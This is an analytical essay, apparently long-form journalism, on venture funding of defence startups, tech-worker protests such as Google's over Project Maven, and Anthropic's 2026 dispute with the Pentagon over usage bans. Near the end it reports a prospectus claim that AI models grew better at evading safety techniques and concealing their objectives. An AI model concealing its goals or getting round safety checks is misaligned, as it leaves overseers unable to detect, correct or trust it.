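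Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) uses the term "American Dynamism" for investing in companies that support the national interest. Katherine Boyle wrote the original essay, and the firm says it now has a $600 million fund for the purpose. In *How to Win the Fight for America* (2023), Boyle says that a strong America makes the world safer and that technology is what maintains order. Alex Karp of Palantir and Nicholas Zamiska go further in *The Technological Republic* (2025), arguing that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to help defend the country that made their success possible.

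Trae Stephens of Anduril told Sourcery that nobody can be a pacifist without a government that holds a monopoly on violence. A pacifist is safe only if somebody else is willing to use force. That is a good reason to think that a country needs weapons, but a country could also get them from state arsenals or existing contractors. The argument gives venture funds a reason to pay for weapons only when combined with the other two premises.

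The way governments use what they buy also weakens the first premise. Deterrence justifies weapons that prevent a war, but a company cannot sell its products for that purpose alone. In the first week of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Palantir's Maven software helped American forces find and strike more than 3,000 targets, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. An investor who backed Palantir for the sake of deterrence would have helped to finance an attack, justified or not.

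Supporters of lifting the bans can reply that elected governments should decide when to use force, and that investors should not overrule them. This argument is weaker for exports, because American voters cannot remove a foreign government that misuses a weapon, as they can their own. Anduril's Palmer Luckey told the Hoover Institution that the United States should be the "world gun store" instead of the world's policeman. He thinks Americans would no longer accept a large ground war on someone else's behalf, so their allies need the means to defend themselves. Luckey conceded that it was reasonable to worry about what allies might do with the weapons.

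Advocates disagree about what "better technology" means in the second premise. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told the Hoover Institution that the United States had prepared for short wars with expensive weapons and had too few of them for a long one. The rate at which American forces used up interceptors against Iran supports him. But he argues mostly for weapons that are cheap and quick to make, rather than for the most advanced ones.

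Critics doubt that new technology reliably makes a country safer. Michael Brenes and William Hartung, writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, point to earlier inventions that were supposed to transform war but fell short (*Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, 2024). They worry that enthusiasm for AI weapons will feed an arms race with China. Pfaff (2020), who writes on military ethics, argues that new technologies can make governments more willing to use force by reducing the risk to individual soldiers.

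In partial answer to this, Stephens told Sourcery that weapons became ever more destructive until 1945, and that armed forces have since been moving towards smaller and more accurate ones. He connects this shift with just war theory, a tradition he traces to Saint Augustine, which requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians. More accurate weapons make that rule easier to obey.

Accuracy reduces the harm from each strike, but total harm also depends on the number of strikes. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed in each strike, and commanders order three times as many strikes because they are cheap and safe for their own side, civilian deaths rise by half. Nobody has shown that this has happened with startups' weapons, but Stephens has not ruled it out. Whether it happens depends as much on how governments behave as on the product.

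Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to treating ethics as something engineers can build into a weapon. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she described ethics as a never-finished practice that people have to cultivate. A precise missile can still hit the wrong house if the intelligence is wrong. Stephens accepts some of this, since he says applying just war theory also means considering how good the information is and whether the action will solve the problem.

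Andreessen Horowitz's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026) offers figures for the third premise. It says that established contractors once needed nearly 30 years to win their first $100 million programme, the first startups to sell to the government needed 15, and the newest need fewer than five. It cites Anduril and Saronic as companies that won a programme of record within about three years.

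The comparison favours startups in several ways. It leaves out startups that never won a large programme, and Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in both of its examples. A $100 million programme was also a much larger purchase when the older contractors were starting out, and the firm does not mention adjusting for inflation. Anduril's first programme of record was probably for the border agency's surveillance towers, which are mainly for deterring migrants and smugglers rather than armies. Startups may well be faster, given how long the Pentagon's major programmes take, but these figures measure only how quickly a few of them made a large sale.

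Schwarz's deeper objection is to the speed itself. In *From Blitzkrieg to Blitzscaling* (2025), she argues that venture capitalists bring habits into the military, such as growing as fast as possible and accepting failure, that can displace slower habits of caution and restraint. The Pentagon's relaxed response to Shield AI's crashes fits her description. The best reply is that a soldier without a working drone may die while officials test a better one. How much testing is enough depends on the product, and a fund that needs large sales within ten years is badly placed to judge.

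Even if all three premises are true, they support a permission to invest much better than a duty. A duty would make sense if startups would otherwise lack the money, which was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. Funds now compete so hard for defence startups that one more does little for deterrence. An investor who refuses can avoid contributing to a weapon, but is unlikely to keep it off the market, because another fund will probably invest instead.

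In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, the philosopher MacIntosh defends the weapons industry, but he separates whether the business is inherently wrong from how a company should act when profit, national security and ordinary business ethics conflict. An investor who decides that the business is not inherently wrong still has to judge how each company acts, including what it sells, to whom, and whether it is honest about its products.

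### Political ties and lobbying

Another objection is that investors emphasise the threats and promote the budgets they profit from. Andreessen Horowitz openly tries to influence policy. In its summit newsletter, the firm promises to remain "the bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington D.C.", champion policies that favour innovation and introduce its companies to buyers. Vice President JD Vance has spoken at one of its American Dynamism events, which The New Yorker describes as a sign of the realignment between Silicon Valley and the New Right. Peter Thiel, co-founder of Palantir, gave about $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

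Some investors and executives now advise the Pentagon directly. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth appointed 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, including Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Marc Andreessen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). The new board also includes Theo Wold of Palantir and Blake Masters, who used to work for Thiel's investment organisation. The Department of War says the board gives independent advice on strategy. Hegseth had removed its previous members in April 2025, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026).

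The Quincy Institute's Responsible Statecraft counted at least eight board members with close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. It also notes that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to defence contractors in 2003. The counts use different definitions, so they show that conflicts of interest are an old problem but not that they have become more common. The board gives advice and does not award contracts. Daniel McCarthy, a new member, saw "no reason" for the United States to join the 12-day war with Iran in 2025.

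In 2023 The New York Times identified at least 50 former Pentagon and national security officials who were working for investment firms with an interest in defence. Michael Obadal, a director at Anduril, moved the other way in 2025, when the Senate confirmed him as under secretary of the Army.

Some venture funds receive money from the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that the department and the Small Business Administration had together committed $150 million to the second fund of Mare Liberum, which invests in maritime technology. In early 2025 the Pentagon published a list of 17 funds, one of them backed by Thiel and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It then stopped announcing new commitments, so outsiders can't easily see which investors benefit.

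Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, sees these developments as a new kind of military-industrial complex. His report for Brown University's Costs of War project, *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), found that the five largest military and intelligence contracts with big technology companies between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. Ceilings are maximum values rather than money committed. Large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also accounted for most of the total, so the figure is weak evidence about startups, though González's argument about influence does not depend on it.

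The best records of lobbying in Europe concern older companies. ENAAT (2023), a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, found that the ten largest EU arms companies and two industry associations had met members of the European Parliament more than 150 times since 2019 and the European Commission hundreds of times since 2014. Counter Balance (2026), another campaign group, criticised the EIB and the EIF for taking part in a Brussels arms fair that the French manufacturer Safran sponsored. Staff at the NATO Innovation Fund urge banks and pension funds to revise their exclusion lists, and the fund also has an interest in the outcome because the companies it owns need later investors.

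Anduril responds to suggestions of favouritism by saying it wins on merit, and its record from before 2025 supports this. While Joe Biden was president, it beat established contractors to its special operations contract and to a place in the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft programme, even though Luckey was a prominent supporter of Donald Trump. None of the ties above shows that an official gave any startup an order it did not deserve.

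But merit is only a partial answer to the objection. A company that makes the best drone in a fair contest still benefits if people who own shares in drone companies have persuaded the government to buy more drones. Someone who profits from a warning may also be right, as Boyle was in 2023 when she said the invasion of Ukraine had begun a more violent age. Given this conflict of interest, it is sensible to check such warnings against sources that don't stand to profit, as one can with Brose's claim about weapons stocks.

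### Daniel Ek and Helsing

Backing weapons makers can also damage an investor's reputation. Daniel Ek, the founder of the music streaming service Spotify, is the clearest recent example. His investment company, Prima Materia, put €100 million into Helsing in 2021, and he became Helsing's chairman. In June 2025 Prima Materia led a €600 million funding round for the company.

Within weeks the American band Deerhoof announced it would take its music off Spotify because it did not want its success tied to military AI. Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard did the same in July, and Massive Attack joined them in September. Spotify replied that it and Helsing were separate companies. Helsing said its products went only to European countries for deterrence and to Ukraine for defence against Russia. Ek had told the Financial Times that he expected criticism and was convinced the investment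 was right for Europe.

The protest was embarrassing but seems to have cost Ek little money. Spotify's paying subscribers rose from 276 million to 281 million between June and September 2025. Ek stepped down as chief executive at the start of 2026 and became executive chairman, but Spotify said this matched how the company already worked, and there is no public evidence that the musicians caused it. Helsing raised a much larger round in July 2026. The musicians also had older complaints about Spotify's royalties, so the investment may not have been their only reason for leaving.

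Ek was unusually exposed because he ran Spotify, a famous consumer business, and the protesting musicians could withdraw their music from it. Most venture firms sell nothing to the public, but their limited partners can be easier to embarrass than the firms, particularly if they are universities, churches or pension funds. This helps to explain why so many bans began with them.

### New values or better returns?

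Investors give both political and financial reasons. Boyle says that it took "a little bit of moral courage" to declare support for America, but in the same speech she calls the policy a strategy for "value creation" and an obvious bet. Alexander Harstrick of J2 Ventures said that limited partners see very few ways to make money, and that the Pentagon is the one institution that has signalled it will spend a lot more (Knobbe Martens). S&P Global (2024) quotes one investor who considered the invasion of Ukraine a turning point and a KPMG adviser who thought that venture funds were looking for growth while the rest of the technology industry slowed down.

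Boyle published her essay in January 2022, as OODA Loop's *Investing in American Dynamism* (2022) records, so it was not a response to the invasion the following month. But Anduril was already worth $4.6 billion by then, and her firm had owned shares in it for years, so the timing does not rule out a financial motive.

Most investors in the United States probably had no strong moral objection to military work, as Tama's interviews from 2015 suggest. If they stayed away for financial reasons, better prospects of profit are enough to explain why they came back. Several may also be sincere patriots, since the prospect of profit makes it easy to act on a belief they already hold.

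The shift at European institutions looks more like a change of judgement. The EIB and the NATO Innovation Fund still refuse to finance tobacco and gambling, which can be very profitable. An institution that cared only about returns would have little reason to accept drone makers and keep rejecting casinos. However, both institutions are owned by governments that want to rearm, so political instructions could have produced the same pattern without anyone at either institution changing their mind. Private investors are a better test, and many of them have relaxed their limits without abolishing them, according to the Sustainability Now podcast.

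Markus Federle, managing partner of Tholus Capital, argues that deterrence requires offensive weapons as well as defensive ones, but the firm also offers strategies limited to dual-use products or defensive weapons for clients who want them (BeBeez). Before Uwe Horstmann became chief executive of the drone maker Stark, his venture firm, Project A, was discussing with its limited partners whether to invest beyond dual-use products.

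Other evidence could separate the two explanations more clearly. If investors' values have changed, they should accept somewhat lower returns from defence than from other sectors, or turn down profitable companies whose customers or products they consider wrong. They should also keep investing when prices fall. Fund agreements signed during a slump would be especially informative. If limited partners allow weapons in those agreements but managers stop buying, the moral objection has gone and investors were attracted by the money. If the bans return as soon as the profits disappear, the change of values was shallow. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 may provide this test, but funds that raised money before it will keep investing under their existing agreements for several years.

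## Employees and founders, from the 2018 protests to recruitment today

Military work also depends on engineers who are willing to do it. From 2018 onwards, employees of several large technology companies protested to stop military or police contracts. They succeeded once, at Google, and mostly failed elsewhere. Defence startups have faced much less protest from their employees, probably because few people who object to weapons apply to work for them.

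### Why companies listen to their engineers

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes employees' influence to their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can withstand the harm to itself. AI specialists had a lot of bargaining power in 2018 because they were scarce. Even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, and a company that lost them could not easily replace them.

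Employees can use this power by complaining to managers, signing a public letter, resigning or declining to join. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general.

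Google depends on the public using its services, so bad publicity can hurt it more than it hurts Palantir, which sells to a few large customers. Employees were in a weaker position because few belonged to a union and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after leaving.

### The Google protest over Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the project's first task was to train software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. Google signed an 18-month contract that September to supply AI tools for this work. The contract was worth an estimated $9 million, but Google's cloud division hoped to win much larger government contracts later.

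Many Google employees first heard about the company's military contract in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. By 4 April, more than 3,100 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Washington Times (2018). They asked Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was intended to save lives.

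In May Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen Google employees were resigning. Some thought people, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to someone's death, and others thought the company should not do military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. The letter had nearly 4,000 signatures by then.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The letter had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but Google let it run out. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Later that month Google published AI principles that ruled out developing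 weapons, or surveillance that violates international norms.

In October Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth billions of dollars. According to Fortune (2018), Google was not sure the work would fit its new principles, and it objected to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. The protest may therefore have influenced this decision too, but Google also had a commercial reason to withdraw.

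The protest hardly slowed Maven. According to the national security publication Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Microsoft and Amazon also took on some of the work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*.

Palantir began working with the Maven team in 2018, while Google was still involved, although people often say it replaced Google. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Palantir as the project's main industry partner since Google left. Its early work was a prototype platform for displaying what the algorithms found, which became the Maven Smart System that American forces used in the war with Iran. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the system's contract ceiling to $1.3 billion.

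### Protests at Microsoft and Amazon

In 2018 some Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract, but it refused. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company should support the people who defend the United States, and that taking part would give it a say in how the military used new technology. The Pentagon awarded Microsoft the contract in October 2019.

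In June 2018 employees of Microsoft, Amazon and the software company Salesforce published open letters during a wider dispute about technology companies' work for American immigration agencies. Belfield classes this campaign as not clearly successful.

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Hundreds of employees signed letters or joined demonstrations because they believed the technology would help Israel's military occupation of Palestinian territory. The companies said the contract was not for military work. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), the contract's terms guaranteed continued service and protected it from outside pressure. In April 2024 Google fired 50 employees after protests over the contract, according to organisers quoted in a CNN report cited in *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025).

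Google gave up Maven but kept Nimbus, probably because of the size of the contracts. Its dependence on the public was the same in both cases, so that cannot explain the difference. Maven brought in about $6 million a year, and a dozen AI specialists on the salaries Belfield quotes would have cost between $3.6 million and $6 million a year to employ. Google had little reason to risk a recruitment problem for so little revenue. It could also leave Maven by not renewing a short contract, whereas it would have had to break the Nimbus contract.

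Microsoft had more to lose from giving in to its employees than Google did over Maven. Microsoft and Amazon already dominated the sale of cloud services to the government, while Google had avoided most military work. The Google protest was also unusually large, with more than 4,000 signatures. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that employees have the best chance of stopping a contract that is small, about to expire and outside their company's main business.

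### Did engineers as a group oppose military work?

The Maven protest encouraged the idea that technology workers in general were against the military, although surveys from the period found that opponents were a minority. In August 2020 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that his company shared "fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and commitments".

The most detailed is by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, a report for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at American companies in six metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. They received 160 responses, a rate of 4 percent. (A later article by CSET gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, which does not match the original report.)

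About 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 7 percent were extremely negative, according to a separate CSET article.

The researchers also gave each person one of five hypothetical contracts and asked whether they would be willing to work on it. The report's text gives separate results for three of the five. The last row of the table is calculated from the overall result of 64 percent willing.

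| Imaginary contract | People asked | Willing to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief | 21 | 86 percent |
| Predicting extreme weather with allies for global disaster relief | 26 | 81 percent |
| Augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in combat | 19 | 42 percent |
| Similar headsets developed with allies, or software for the Pentagon's back office | 52 | About 55 percent |

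The groups are very small. Eight of the 19 people asked about headsets for American soldiers were willing to work on them, so the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent. Even so, the difference in willingness between disaster relief and combat work is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most common response to the combat projects was to avoid working on them, and hardly anyone would have resigned or protested in public. A manager could therefore have staffed such a project with volunteers, and the employees who objected might never have been counted as opponents. The Maven resignations were an extreme reaction even among people who disliked military work.

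The low response rate is the survey's main weakness. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer, or opponents may have ignored an email about the Pentagon. The researchers also tried an invitation that didn't mention national defence and got about the same response rate, which is mildly reassuring. More than half of the respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and they were more positive than the rest.

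A larger RAND survey had similar results but an even lower response rate, 1.1 percent. Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND collected answers from 1,178 software engineers at defence contractors and large Silicon Valley companies, and from graduates of leading computer science departments. At least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to Executive Gov (2022), a news site about the federal government. But nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against attack.

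Both surveys suggest that objections to particular uses are much more common than objections to all military work. In the RAND survey, 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without human supervision, but respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective uses, including shooting down uncrewed weapons. In the CSET survey, 59 percent said the best reason to refuse Pentagon work was the risk of doing harm. Nearly half of those with negative views said they would be more willing to work on projects unrelated to combat.

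The Google letter ruled out "warfare technology" of every kind, which is probably further than most engineers would have gone. A company that makes anti-drone interceptors should find it easier to recruit than one that makes autonomous attack drones, even if both sell only to armed forces.

Executives seem to have been at least as willing as their staff to do military work. Bowne surveyed and interviewed business leaders at commercial AI companies and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer but disliked its contracts. That fits what Tama heard from technology executives in 2015.

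More recently, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Its results on military work cover 90 people who were in their final year or had just graduated, about two-thirds of them in Canada. Of these, 48 percent had no concern about military use of their labour, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Fifty-eight percent of men were unconcerned, compared with 30 percent of other respondents.

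The students also underestimated how concerned their field was about military work. They guessed that 17 percent of people in computer science shared their concern, although nearly twice that share of the students were concerned. This could discourage protest, because an employee who expects little support is less likely to start a petition.

### Why protests have less effect now

In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that the number later grew to about 1,000. This time Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and planned to continue. It had already removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles in February 2025. Employees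 of other AI companies also wrote letters about military contracts in 2026.

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks layoffs have weakened employees' position and executives now hope AI will replace some engineers. She also says Google learned from the 2018 protest and closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new deal, or even about the letter. The smaller number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that Google's employees have come to approve of military work.

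Belfield wrote in 2020 that employees might lose influence as universities trained more AI specialists and companies moved from research to more routine work. He thought a larger AI community might also be less united. But he expected demand for AI skills to keep growing, and did not foresee that companies might use AI to manage with fewer engineers.

Competition has also made it easier for managers to resist employee protests. In 2018 Google could present itself as a company that stayed out of war. By May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted contract terms similar to Google's, so engineers who wanted to leave in protest had fewer large AI companies to choose from.

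For students, the weak job market seems to matter more than the politics. Those surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six factors in choosing a job. One said they would be "grateful to have any type of computing science job at all". Several argued that somebody else would do the work if they refused, which is roughly what happened with Maven.

### Where defence founders and their staff come from

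Many founders of defence companies already wanted to do military work. Three of Anduril's five founders had worked at Palantir. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng and Saronic's co-founder Dino Mavrookas are former Navy SEALs, and Florian Seibel of Quantum Systems flew helicopters for the German army. Torsten Reil, who ran a video game company before co-founding Helsing, is closer to the popular idea of a civilian technologist who turned to defence.

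Former Palantir employees brought to defence startups their experience of selling to the government and Palantir's practice of sending engineers to work alongside users, as Anduril later did in Iraq and Syria. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also invested through his venture firm, 8VC.

SpaceX taught its employees to design and manufacture complicated hardware quickly for a government customer. Some former employees founded Castelion, for example, which makes hypersonic missiles. A new company that hires people with this experience can avoid some of the mistakes a software engineer might make in their first factory.

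Defence companies recruit openly on their military purpose. In 2020 Karp set Palantir apart from the rest of the technology industry, adding, "we have chosen sides". In 2025 Anduril ran a recruitment campaign with the slogan "Don't Work at Anduril", joking about the reasons people might stay away. Messages like these put off some good engineers, but they reduce the risk that a company will hire people who later object to its products.

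Anduril has grown from a dozen employees to about 7,000, so it has found enough people willing to make weapons. But hiring figures do not show how many engineers refused to apply, and companies seldom publish how many applications they receive or how many candidates turn down their offers.

Money has made these jobs more attractive. In October 2026 Anduril offered to buy up to $1.3 billion of shares from employees, an average of about $186,000 for each of its 7,000 staff, although early employees will have far more to sell than recent recruits. In 2017 an engineer who left Google for a defence startup had to accept shares that might never be worth anything. Recruits can now see from Palantir's 2020 stock market listing and Anduril's share sale that such shares can be turned into cash.

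Owning shares also gives employees a reason not to protest. Maven was too small to affect the value of a Google engineer's shares, so engineers who opposed it risked little money unless they resigned. An Anduril employee who campaigned against a major weapons contract could lower the value of their shares. However, an employee who has already sold enough shares can more easily afford to leave.

### Changed minds or different employers?

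Ross Fubini, an early Anduril investor, believes that the war in Ukraine changed engineers' minds. It may have changed some, but there seems to be no published survey that used the same questions with similar engineers before and after the invasion. The student survey doesn't show whether engineers changed their minds, because it covered a different group and measured concern, not willingness to work on a project. A huge majority of RAND's respondents already supported defending NATO allies in early 2021, so the war could not have reduced opposition to that principle by much.

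There is some direct evidence that people with different views choose different employers. Some of the AI professionals Aiken and colleagues surveyed said that concerns about the Pentagon had influenced where they chose to work. Those who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive, but the work may have changed their minds, or they may have been willing to do it from the start.

A defence startup can seem to show that attitudes have changed even if nobody's views have, because it can hire people who were already willing to do military work. Suppose a technology company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 250 object to military work, and a defence startup hires 100 of the other 750. Nobody at the startup objects, and the share of objectors at the older company rises from 25 to almost 28 percent.

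Sorting therefore helps to explain why Anduril has had no equivalent of the Maven protest, but not why Google's employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018. Weaker bargaining power explains that better, and it also allows for a third possibility, that many engineers still object to some military work but do it anyway. The survey asked students about issues such as military work and privacy. Among those who were worried about an issue and had applied to a company involved in it, only 55 percent said that knowing about the company's record made them less likely to apply.

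## What AI companies gain and lose by selling to the military

Anduril depends on armed forces and security agencies for its revenue, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell mostly to civilians. Anduril loses no customers by signing a new missile contract, because people who object to weapons wouldn't buy from it anyway. A general AI company that takes military work may lose subscribers, business customers and engineers, who together matter far more to it than the Pentagon does.

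In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received awards with the same maximum that summer. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly over the two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year.

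Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its share prospectus in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The agreement could have supplied about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue when it was signed, but only about 0.3 percent a year later. By then, terms that drove away 0.3 percent of the company's other business would have cost it more than the agreement brought in. These percentages exclude income from the Pentagon's use of Claude through other companies' platforms and from defence contractors that built Claude into their own products.

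Companies have reasons beyond current revenue to want this work. The Pentagon could become a much larger customer, and some executives think democracies should have the best AI. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024" and intended to continue.

### How the companies' rules changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. The company then deleted those words, as The Intercept reported, but kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons". Under the new wording, an army could use OpenAI's models for paperwork or cybersecurity. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones.

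At the time of the Maven protest, Google pledged not to build weapons or other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It kept that pledge until February 2025, when it replaced its list of prohibited uses with a promise of human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The new wording leaves much more to Google's judgement than the old pledge, which an outsider could have used to check whether a missile guidance system was allowed.

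Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept some bans. The California district court found that by January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of Claude to run weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

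These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans on a model it had already delivered. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance even though it knew about the bans.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Under this provision, a supplier cannot prohibit uses that the law allows. Some existing limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy rather than acts of Congress, so a defence secretary can change them.

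### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if they could not agree.

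Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers security and may be excluded from government systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

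Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

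Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it runs on. The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was narrower. Anthropic told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A memorandum two days later gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

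Negotiations had continued in the meantime. On 2 March, Michael signed the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side argued

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic. That objection could stop applying as models improve. Its objection to surveillance was that the law had not kept up with the technology. For example, agencies can buy commercial data about people's movements, and an AI model could turn millions of these records into profiles of individuals far faster than human analysts could. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this unless Congress or the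 courts prohibited it.

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's policies, argues the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if it supplies an essential system and reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be sure they can rely on it.

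Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions to the bans if the Pentagon called them in real time. The Pentagon had good reason to reject the offer, because a commander under missile attack could hardly wait for a company's permission. But Judge Rita Lin of the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

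The technical part of the Pentagon's case was weaker. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery, but the Pentagon tests each new model first, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would not be enough.

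Anthropic's own prospectus gives that last worry some support. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), the company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. If the developer has trouble detecting hidden behaviour, the Pentagon's testers may miss it too. But that is a reason for caution about every advanced AI model, including those of the companies that replaced Anthropic.

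### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while she heard the case. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and broken the law it had used for one of the designations.

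Lin relied heavily on the government's words and behaviour. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and Michael's memorandum gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic, and later discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

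The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, instead upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the military's needs during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

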